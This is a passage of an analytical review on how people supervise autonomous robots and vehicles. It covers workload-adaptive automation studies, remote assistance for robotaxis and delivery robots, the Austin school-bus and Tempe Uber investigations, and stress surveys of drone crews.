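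*An adaptive supervisory-based human-robot teaming architecture* (Heard, 2019) describes a pilot study in which adapting to the operator's workload improved overall performance, but only 18 people took part. Ten had no adaptation, and the other eight were divided among three adaptive versions, which changed the automation, the form of communication or both. One or two skilled people could have made any of these versions look better than it was. In the versions that let people retune the radio by voice, the software accepted whatever they said as correct, which may have raised their scores. No group had the extra automation throughout, so the experiment cannot show that adapting it was better than leaving it on.

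### Help for people who show signs of overload

Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system*, allowed for individual differences in a different way. At the University of Central Florida, 62 students watched a map for changes, such as an icon appearing or moving, while a simulated ground robot patrolled. In some periods, they also had to spot threats in the robot's video. The researchers recorded brain activity, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, heart activity and eye movements. For each student, the software used only the measures that had changed noticeably between one task and two.

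Every 30 seconds, the software examined the previous two minutes of data, and it responded only after three high readings in a row. It therefore could not respond until at least three minutes into a session. That might be soon enough for a long busy period, but not when a supervisor has 30 seconds to rescue a stuck robot.

Once triggered, the robot's help was a beep at every change on the map until the end of the 15-minute session. Students who had not triggered it in the first ten minutes got the same beep for the last five. With two tasks to do, students who triggered the help went from correctly identifying 39% of changes to 56%, while the others went from 44% to 52%.

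Teo and colleagues did not assign students to the two groups at random, so this result does not establish that help works better when it responds to workload. The students who triggered the help started with lower scores, though not significantly lower, which left them more room to improve. They also got the beep earlier in the session, when they may have been less tired. To isolate the value of the trigger, the researchers would have had to withhold or delay the beep for some students whose readings were high.

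The trigger was also not very selective. It responded to 15 of the 62 students in the session where a second task was added, and to ten in the session with only one task. The comparison is a little harsh, because the second task began after five minutes and the system had only five more minutes to detect overload. Still, many students who probably needed help did not trigger it. Among students doing one task, false alarms on the map rose with triggered help and fell with imposed help.

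The beep had drawbacks as well. With two tasks, students in both groups more often misjudged what kind of change had occurred and spotted fewer threats in the video. The workload index also rose when the beep was imposed. Teo and colleagues suggest that the sound drew attention away from the other task. The system could not correct this because it never withdrew the help once it had started.

### Suggesting a change or imposing it

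The US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, tested how a system should hand over a task, but not whether adapting to workload is useful. In it, 24 Army pilots did four tasks at once, similar to those in the Vanderbilt test but on one screen. The researchers thought it was not yet feasible to turn noisy physiological signals into useful actions, so their software estimated workload from a model of how demanding each combination of tasks was. Two pilots facing the same events and doing the same tasks would therefore get the same estimate, even if one was struggling.

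When the estimated workload was too high, the software either suggested automating a task or automated it without the pilot's approval. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for a change. Each pilot tried all four combinations for ten minutes each.

Pilots correctly answered more questions testing their understanding of the situation when handoffs were voluntary. Average scores rose from 0.70 to 0.85 without the panel and from 0.57 to 0.82 with it. One sample question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which is easier to remember for pilots who turned the automation on themselves. A robot supervisor similarly has to know which robots are driving themselves, but that is only part of understanding a robot's problem. Pilots also scored much better on the radio task with voluntary handoffs.

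The study's conclusion about transparency is less convincing. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and made pilots worse at multitasking, monitoring and anticipating events, and they recommend hiding it by default. But their own averages for all three abilities were better with the panel. Scores for anticipating events, for example, averaged about 0.29 without it and 0.63 with it. NASA-TLX workload scores ranged only from 59.9 to 62.2 across the four combinations. Until someone resolves this contradiction, designers should not use the study as a reason to hide a robot's reasoning.

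### How to isolate the value of measuring workload

Two older experiments that Parasuraman and colleagues describe came closer to testing timing on its own. In one, people supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle while also watching for changes on a map, and software could identify the drone's targets for them. They noticed more map changes when the software came on only if they had been missing more than half of them than when it came on regardless of their performance. In the other, military air traffic controllers had an aid for planning aircraft descents. Their pupils and heart activity indicated less workload when the aid was on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time or only in light traffic.

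Both results suggest that the timing of help matters. But the triggers were missed changes and the amount of traffic, so neither system needed to measure workload to decide when to help. A robot team's software already records how many robots are waiting and for how long. Eye trackers and heart monitors are worth adding only if they lead to better results than these records do.

An experiment to test this would have to give people exactly the same help in every condition and vary only when they got it. In the Tufts task, for example, all the robots would name the damaged tube, and only the waiting and reminding would depend on the condition. Researchers could then compare a workload trigger with five alternatives:

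| Alternative | When people get the help | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Never | Whether the help and its trigger are useful together |
| Constant help | All the time | Whether it is better to withdraw the help sometimes |
| Borrowed timing | At times recorded from someone else's session | Whether the help has to follow this person's workload |
| Task trigger | When too many robots are waiting | Whether measuring the person adds anything to the robots' records |
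| Operator's choice | When the person asks for it | Whether the system chooses better moments than the person |

The most direct test is to give each person help at the times recorded in someone else's session, which keeps the amount of help the same and removes only the link to the person's own workload. This test would fail in a task like the one at Tufts, where the work sped up in every trial, because the help would still tend to arrive at busy moments. For the test to work, the busy periods would have to come at different times in different sessions, with some quiet periods in between.

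The researchers would also need to assign conditions at random and keep everyone in the analysis, including people who never trigger the help. They should count correct interventions made in time. They should also record workload separately from the signal that triggers the help, so they can tell how many of the system's alarms were false.

An experiment comparing well-timed with badly timed help would have to be larger than the one at Tufts, because timing probably makes less difference than giving specific help instead of a vague announcement. Judging by how much the Tufts results varied, researchers would need about 40 pairs, each trying both conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two repairs per trial.

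## Field trials and working robot fleets

Field trials and working fleets are closer to the supervisor's actual job than laboratory experiments, where researchers decide when a robot gets into trouble. In field trials, real terrain and hardware cause the problems, and in a working fleet these can occur at any hour for years. However, field trials usually involve very few operators, and the companies that run fleets choose which figures to publish.

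### Underground search with and without the operator's directions

Team CSIRO Data61, which tied for the top score in the Subterranean Challenge final, tested what its operators added to the robots' own abilities. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* covers 16 missions lasting ten hours in total. In the first four, which were hour-long runs in natural caves, an operator steered robots directly for less than 4% of the time. This suggested that the robots might manage without an operator, so the researchers ran the other 12 missions as a controlled comparison at a test site in Brisbane.

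In each half-hour mission, three or four ground robots searched for 16 objects among ramps, rocks, stairs and dead ends. In six missions, the operator could steer the robots, give them waypoints or mark areas to explore first. In the other six, labeled "autonomous", the operator could not direct the robots after launch. The operator checked the robots' finds in all 12 missions because the detection software raised many false alarms.

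| Result | Operator could direct the robots | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects scored, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time from detection to the operator's first look | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from first look to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

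Operators used the joystick for only about two minutes per mission. The robots spent 70% of the time on tasks or in areas the operator had chosen, finding their own way. Directions helped most where the robots got stuck. On one course, the robots failed to explore beyond a narrow gap until an operator guided them through it. On an easier course, robots exploring without directions once found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the team with directions.

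The nine extra objects probably overstate the value of directing the robots. In one autonomous mission, two objects didn't count because they were classified after time ran out. The rules also barred operators in autonomous missions from correcting a reported object's label or position, even when the image showed the mistake. Operators who could direct the robots could also make these corrections, and one said that doing so earned at least one point.

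Both operators rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could intervene to direct the robots. The two average delays between detecting a find and scoring it then added up to about 3 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 1 minute 39 seconds when the operator only checked finds. If the find were an injured person, help would start nearly two minutes later.

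The order of the missions may explain part of this difference. Each operator first directed the robots through a course, then watched them search the same course on their own. By the second mission, the operator had already seen many of the objects, which would make the finds easier and quicker to check. Nobody had asked the operators to file reports quickly. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the delay came from dividing attention between the robots and the reports.

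Interviews after each mission help explain how operators spend their time. One operator could not tell that a robot's motor had failed until he turned to that robot and saw that it had not moved. He wanted an alert, which would have shortened the robot's wait time. He also said he could do nothing else once he picked up the joystick.

After watching the autonomous missions, both operators said the robots were more capable than they had thought. One recalled a cave run in which operators who distrusted the autonomy took control and caused robots to roll over. This fits Perkins and colleagues' finding that fan-out depends on what the operator believes about the robots. Having new supervisors watch a few missions without touching the controls might be an easy way to correct those beliefs.

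The trial had only two operators, each with about 100 earlier missions, so a novice might have helped less or even done harm. Safety observers carrying an emergency stop followed every robot, and one operator said this made him worry less. A supervisor at a real disaster would have that worry as well.

### Robotaxis that ask for help

Waymo, a robotaxi company, uses remote assistance on a much larger scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of agents on duty worldwide at about 70 on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent, or fewer if some are charging or parked. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Some of the US agents belong to a team that handles collisions and emergency services,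 so fewer than 70 are available for routine questions.

The fleet has grown since then. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* put it at more than 3,800 vehicles in September 2026, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at about 4,000 to 4,500 in October. The figure of 70 agents dates from February. If it had not changed by October, there would have been 57 to 64 vehicles per agent.

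These ratios are far higher than those in the experiments, where people often struggled with four to 15 robots. But Waymo's agents answer questions from individual cars rather than monitoring a set of vehicles. A car sends a question when a situation is ambiguous, and it can use or reject the agent's answer, although in the Austin school-bus case a car acted on a wrong one.

With this arrangement, the agent no longer has to notice most problems, but still has to work out what is happening around the car, having not been following it. The arrangement also relies on the car to detect when it needs help. If the car makes a mistake without detecting it, it sends no request, and an agent who only answers requests has no reason to check on it.

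### Seconds of advice or minutes of driving

Tesla's remote operators can also drive the car as a final step after all other interventions have failed, according to a company letter quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. Independent en Español's *Tesla reconoció que, en “raras ocasiones”, sus robotaxis pueden ser manejados* reports that an operator can take over only when the car is travelling at about 3 km/h or less, and can then drive it at up to 16 km/h (10 mph). Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

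Driving a car out of trouble remotely can take minutes, whereas an agent might confirm that a road is clear within seconds. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites a study by Jean Scholtz and colleagues in which interventions in remote driving averaged 161 seconds. The figure probably comes from off-road vehicles, which the team studied in *Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2003). They later compared interventions in arid and wooded terrain in *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2004). Nickerson and Skiena warn against generalising from one study and note that better interfaces might shorten interventions. Moving a robotaxi a few metres to the kerb could take much less time.

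Still, long interventions make it hard for one person to look after several vehicles. Nickerson and Skiena imagine three cars that drive themselves everywhere except at roundabouts, where a single operator has to steer them. If the cars can pull over, each can wait until the operator is free. If they have to keep moving with the traffic, two may reach a roundabout at once, and the only safe plan is to send the cars through the city one by one. The operator's fan-out is then one, however well the cars drive on other roads.

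### The missing number

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote assistance. None of them disclosed how often people intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Tesla said the answer would reveal trade secrets. The engineer Missy Cummings, who helped develop the fan-out formula that includes wait time, told reporters that companies hide the rate because it would show how limited their systems are.

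Without that rate, the number of vehicles per agent says little about how busy the agents are. One can calculate only how many requests they could handle:

requests per vehicle per hour = agents × 3,600 × utilisation / (seconds per request × vehicles)

If all 70 agents answer requests, each request takes 10 seconds, and the company keeps utilisation at the 70% rule of thumb, the agents could answer 17,640 requests an hour, or about 5.9 per vehicle. Since Waymo reports over 400,000 rides a week, this would allow about seven requests per ride. The table shows how much the result depends on the length of a request.

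| Time per request | Requests per vehicle per hour, 3,000 vehicles | Requests per vehicle per hour, 4,500 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 30 s | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 161 s | 0.37 (one every 2.7 hours) | 0.24 (one every 4.1 hours) |

The published figures are consistent with each Waymo car needing ten seconds of advice either once or six times an hour. At the lower rate, Waymo's agents have plenty of time to spare, and underload may be a greater risk than overload. At the higher rate, they are near their limit, and a larger fleet would need more agents.

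A high rate of requests for help would not necessarily mean that a company's cars are dangerous. A car that requests help at every blocked lane may be safer than one that proceeds when uncertain. Judging safety would also require knowing how often cars make mistakes without requesting help and how often the agents give wrong answers.

### When many cars ask at once

Requests arriving at random would hardly ever wait if 70 agents shared a single queue at 70% utilisation. But this depends on the cars needing help at different times.

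On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, which added to the congestion.

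A queue can grow quickly when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. For example, ten agents who take 10 seconds per request can answer 60 requests a minute. If 80 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After five minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 100 seconds for an agent. The agents may still be answering as quickly and accurately as before, so measuring their time per request would not reveal the delay.

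The delays also affected emergency services. At least three Waymo cars got in their way, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according to an account of a city hearing from San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

In Fortune (2025), the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman called the disruption an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He said self-driving cars generally stop and request help when they can't determine what to do. That works for a single car, but when dozens stop on the same streets, they can block traffic and each other.

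Answering requests in order may not clear such a jam. A legal analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have to free one car before another could move. This may be difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. The original fan-out formula has the same weakness because it assumes that robots are independent.

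A company could prepare by keeping extra agents on call, applying one answer to every car at the same junction, or having the cars send fewer confirmation requests in a power cut. The last option needs no extra staff, but it is safe only if the cars make good enough decisions without confirmation.

### Network delay and the time to understand a scene

The companies in the Senate inquiry reported average one-way delays from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds on average and 500 at worst, and Nuro reported 200. Motional's images took 300 milliseconds to reach the agent, and the agent's replies took 80 to return. Waymo reported about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

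When remote agents give advice, these delays are short compared with the time a person needs to understand what is happening. At 250 milliseconds each way, the network adds half a second, while drone pilots in the FleetScape pilot sessions needed about five seconds just to regain situation awareness. Moving Waymo's overseas agents to the United States would save about a fifth of a second per exchange, much less than a display that made the scene clear one second sooner.

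Delay matters much more for remote driving because it affects every correction the driver makes. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car moving at 10 mph would travel about 2.2 metres before a remote driver's response could take effect, even if the driver reacted instantly. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no research or federal standard sets a limit for advice.

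Average delays also leave out failed connections. Several companies told the inquiry that their cars are often designed to move to a safe state, typically at the side of the road, if they cannot reach an agent in time. The public would learn more from how often this happens, and whether the car always finds somewhere safe to stop, than from the average delay.

### Delivery robots in Seoul

Pavement delivery robots are slower and lighter than cars and can usually wait for help at less risk. The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026) describes a service in Seoul's Gangnam district that grew from four robots in February 2025 to more than 20. One remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start, and interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level.

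These numbers come from a 2 December 2026 announcement by Woowa Brothers, the operating company, not from a scientific study. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo also presents them as the company's own results in *배민 배달로봇 ‘딜리’ 상용화 2년…99.2% 스스로 달린다*. Neither source explains how the company defined an intervention or how it decided that one person could manage 20 robots.

The 99.2% figure is a share of distance, despite the word "journeys" in the English headline. If each delivery involved 2 kilometres of driving and a person had to help for 16 metres of it, the robots would cover 99.2% of the distance alone but complete no journey unaided. Help given while a robot stands still might not affect the percentage, however long it takes.

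Woowa Brothers credits a change in how its operators work. They once watched every robot continuously, but now the system gives them a specific task only when a robot needs help. This is the clearest example from a working fleet of replacing constant watching with alerts. However, the robots also needed less help. If each intervention took as long as before, an eightfold drop in interventions could by itself raise the limit from two or three robots to between 16 and 24, once operators no longer had to watch them all. The announcement doesn't include enough information to determine how much each change contributed.

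It is also unclear what happens when several robots need help at once. If one person covers the whole fleet of just over 20, the second robot has to wait. Any such delays have not stopped the service from getting faster, since average delivery time fell by 17% between March 2025 and October 2026 even though the average distance rose by 17%. There could still be a few very long waits that barely affect the average.

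The company previously used far more staff. The Asia Business Daily's *Now Baemin Robots Deliver Even in Parks* describes an earlier service with one remote and one on-site operator for every robot. At one of two Seoul sites that researchers visited for *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), an employee watched from a distance while two to five robots worked. Those robots belonged to companies in a government-backed project, so such staffing was not unusual.

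Counting only remote operators also leaves out other people's work. In the fieldwork for *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), employees returned robots for charging and recorded their performance, while shop staff loaded food, dealt with problems and checked a separate robot app. One worker alone at a counter could not keep up. A company can reduce its operators' workload partly by passing tasks to people who are not included in its staffing ratio.

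In the United States, Serve Robotics runs more than 2,000 delivery robots. In December 2026, it announced that new navigation software had cut supervisor interventions by a third (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). If the remaining interventions take no longer than before, each supervisor could handle up to 50% more robots. But the robots also moved more than 50% faster in difficult, crowded places. A supervisor's workload depends on the number of interventions per hour, and faster robots meet more obstacles per hour, so interventions could fall per kilometre without falling per hour.

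### How many drones per pilot?

Regulators could avoid relying on company estimates by capping the number of robots per person. The US Federal Aviation Administration did this for small commercial drones in its Part 107 rules of 2016, which bar a pilot from flying more than one at a time without a waiver. Such a rule is easy to check and prevents one drone from waiting while its pilot deals with another.

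A fixed limit on drones per operator suits some jobs much better than others. In Porat and colleagues' studies, operators could watch 15 to 17 drones for faults but struggled to control three on unrelated missions. A limit of three would waste most of an operator's capacity when watching for faults, while a limit of 15 would be dangerous when the missions are unrelated. A regulator could instead require a company to show that its pilots still respond correctly and in time when several drones need help at once. That would be harder to enforce, and the result would apply only to the kind of mission tested.

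### What new laws would reveal

According to a March press release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Markey asked the US road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and was working on a bill that would set standards for where agents work, their qualifications and network delay. The bill would also require companies to report on their operations. He does not appear to have introduced it by early December 2026.

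Other proposals cover parts of the problem. The AV Safety Data Act, which Senator Edward J. Markey introduced in January, would make companies report distance driven, injuries and unplanned stops (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The May text of a transport bill would require driverless trucks' remote assistants to work in the United States (Hoodline, 2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill to set standard procedures for robotaxis that encounter emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026).

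Unplanned stops would be useful evidence, because some happen when help comes too late. But a car can also follow wrong advice without stopping. Rules on where agents work would shorten the network delay slightly, but they would not show how long agents take to answer or how often they are right.

The public figures from these fleets include no response times, error rates or workload measures for the people who help the robots. Workload would need to be measured separately, but companies could supply the rest from their own logs: requests per hour of driving, the time from each request to a correct answer, and the share of wrong answers. They would need to report the slowest responses and the busiest hours separately, because a day like 20 December would barely change a year's average.

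## Accident investigations and surveys of operator stress

Accident investigators can examine a single mistake closely, using video and logs that companies rarely publish. In surveys, operators report on months of work, which no laboratory session can reproduce.

### The school bus in Austin

The clearest public case of a remote agent's mistake comes from Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported the first facts in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

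At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a school bus in Texas stopped on a five-lane street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required other drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent a question to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and then the agent answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

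The agent's answer was therefore wrong, and the car drove on after receiving it. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent made the mistake. It doesn't include the agent's response time, any measure of workload, what the agent could see on the screen, how long the agent had been on shift or how many other requests were waiting.

An overloaded agent might have answered too quickly, but an agent with plenty of time could have made the same mistake if the picture was unclear or if the agent saw only a single frame in which the flashing lights were dark. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, since hiring more agents might reduce the workload but would not make the picture clearer.

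The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Both explanations seem unlikely. The agent worked in Michigan, while the Waymo agents who need only a local licence work overseas. The typical delay from a US centre is only a fraction of a second, and the stop arms were still out after the answer arrived.

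In a news article, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car to send its question. The preliminary report describes both events but does not state that one caused the other.

The NTSB does not appear to have published a final report as of early December 2026. When it opened the investigation in January, it expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. It has since added another case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

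### A narrow question

The agent had to give one answer to two questions: whether the vehicle was a school bus, and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its lights off. The agent might also have been unsure which signals to check, since a bus has turn signals too. With separate questions, an agent who recognised the bus but missed the lights would at least have confirmed that it was a school bus, and the car could have treated the second answer with more caution.

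Neither question is about what the car should do, and an agent can answer both without thinking about children crossing the road or whether the law applies to oncoming traffic. Koopman (2026) argues in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* that the right response to a stop sign depends on context, and that an agent has to gain situation awareness before acting.

Narrow questions still have advantages. They leave the driving decision to software that has a better view of the surroundings. Agents can also answer them faster than they could work out every scene from the beginning, which keeps queues short and lets each agent handle more cars. But speed mattered little in this case, because the car had already stopped and could have waited until the bus moved off.

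A safer version of the question might be "Does the car have to stay stopped for this bus?", with the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell". The screen could show a few seconds of video so that the agent could see flashing lights. The preliminary report does not establish whether the agent already had video or a way to express doubt.

### A car that accepts a wrong answer

All seven robotaxi companies in Markey's inquiry said that a wrong answer should not be dangerous, because the car can reject it. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Koopman replied to the claim that the computer rejects bad advice with "Apparently not for school buses."

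The assurance is more convincing for some mistakes than for others. If an agent tells a car to drive forward and the car's sensors detect a person in the way, the car has independent evidence against the advice. But if the car requests help because its software is uncertain whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

The car can still weigh the answer against what it has already detected. Suppose cars send 1,000 such questions, the signals are active in 900 cases, and agents are right 98% of the time. Agents will correctly answer "No" in 98 of the 100 cases where the signals are inactive, and wrongly answer "No" in 18 of the 900 where they are active. About 16% of the 116 "No" answers are therefore wrong, although agents are wrong only 2% of the time overall.

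If the car needed a "No" from two agents before it moved, and their errors were independent, fewer than one in 250 of these double answers would be wrong. Two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake, so the benefit would be smaller in practice. The second check would add work only for "No" answers, where an error could kill a child. A "Yes" would not need a second check, because a wrong one only keeps the car waiting.

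The agent's mistake is also separate from an earlier software fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too soon. The software had classified them as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, two months before the agent's wrong answer.

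Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, and that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how many of the other violations involved an agent, so they can't be counted as evidence about human error.

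One wrong answer is also not enough to estimate an error rate. Waymo told CBS News that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, but it has not published how many of these encounters lead to a question or how many answers are wrong. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. The same mistake in a city without them may leave no public record.

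### The test-vehicle death in Tempe

In an earlier case, on the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Unlike the car in Austin, which requested help and got a wrong answer, this car gave its operator no warning until it was too late, and the operator was not watching. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the trip from the car's sensors, an inward-facing camera and phone records.

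The operator sat in the driver's seat rather than working remotely, but her job was still to watch a car that drove itself and take over in an emergency. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. Of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent nearly 11 (34%) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened.

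| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down until about 1 s before impact |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
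| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Hands over control at 39 mph | Starts to steer |
| 0.7 s after impact | Moving at 37 mph | Brakes |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The design relied on the operator to notice the danger during that second, but did not alert her when the pause began.

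The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The street was lit, and the operator would have had a clear view of the pedestrian for at least 5.6 seconds. In a later test, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, a distance the car would cover in almost ten seconds at 45 mph. But that officer knew what to look for, so the test is a generous estimate of what an operator would notice on an ordinary evening.

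About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the same operator that its automation was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. This suggests she could respond promptly to an alert, even on a trip when she often looked away. But this is only one event, and she may have been watching the road at the time.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late for her to prevent the crash. The car's original Volvo safety system might have done better, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and automatically started braking 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.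 They still support Bainbridge's argument that fast failures need an automatic response.

### What the company could have noticed

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing cause. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a simpler tablet. This change allowed Uber to put more cars on the road.

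The NTSB found that going from two operators to one increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. The loss of the safeguard seems more important in this crash. The operator had not needed to use the tablet for the last 19 minutes, so extra recording work can't explain why she was looking down. A colleague in the next seat might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian.

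Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary record, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

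A clean record like hers is weak evidence that an operator is monitoring the road. As long as the car made no serious mistake, an operator who watched television would have produced the same results as one who watched the road. Uber could have told them apart only by checking where its operators looked or testing how they responded to a failure.

The device records were more reliable than the operator's own account. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction, and her phone records showed that the phone had been streaming television. Someone who has just been in a fatal crash has strong reasons to give a favourable account, and may also remember the crash badly.

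When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. The earlier limit was ten hours of driving.

The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor in this crash. The operator had had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. The shorter shifts may be sensible, but they would not have prevented the crash, since an operator can stop watching a reliable machine long before becoming tired.

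### Surveys of drone crews

Neither investigation measured stress. The best-known surveys of operator stress are of military drone crews, who work in shifts around the clock, often thousands of kilometres from their aircraft. Around 2010, the psychologist Wayne Chappelle and others at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine began to survey both the pilots and the sensor operators, who control the cameras.

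In results released in 2011, nearly half of the crew members reported high work stress. They mainly blamed long hours and frequent shift changes, which they linked to a shortage of staff. These causes have nothing to do with weapons, so they could also create stress in other remote work, such as at a robotaxi centre that runs all night with too few people.

Researchers often measure exhaustion with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire on which people rate how often they feel, for example, drained by their work, from "never" to "every day". With NASA-TLX, they rate one task that has just ended. An operator could rate every hour of a shift as moderately demanding and still be exhausted after six months of night work.

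Exhaustion also differs from trauma. In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (2014), Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3% of 1,084 operators reported symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder. The rate in medical records was below 1%. The survey may overstate the disorder because a questionnaire cannot diagnose it, but some operators may also hide symptoms from doctors who can ground them. An employer that relied on medical records or sick leave could miss much of the strain on its staff.

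These surveys record how people felt, not whether they gave correct instructions in time, so they cannot show that stress caused errors. A crew member who has made a serious mistake may feel stressed because of it, and a badly run unit could cause both stress and mistakes. The most exhausted people may also have left before the survey or been too busy to answer it. Crews who blame understaffing give useful evidence about their working conditions, but only a change in staffing could test whether they are right.

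No comparable survey of robotaxi or delivery-robot operators appears to have been published. In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), Missy Cummings warns that a stressed remote operator could put lives at risk. Her experience with military aircraft makes the warning worth taking seriously, but it does not show how stressed robotaxi agents are. The requests they handle may be short and routine, and they do not fire weapons, but they may have less control over their pace of work than a crew with a single aircraft.

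### What staffing and shifts add

The fan-out formulas treat the operator as equally capable at every hour, and they do not include the number of people a company must employ to keep one seat filled around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so one seat takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, sickness, training and breaks. With three people per seat, each would work 56 hours a week.

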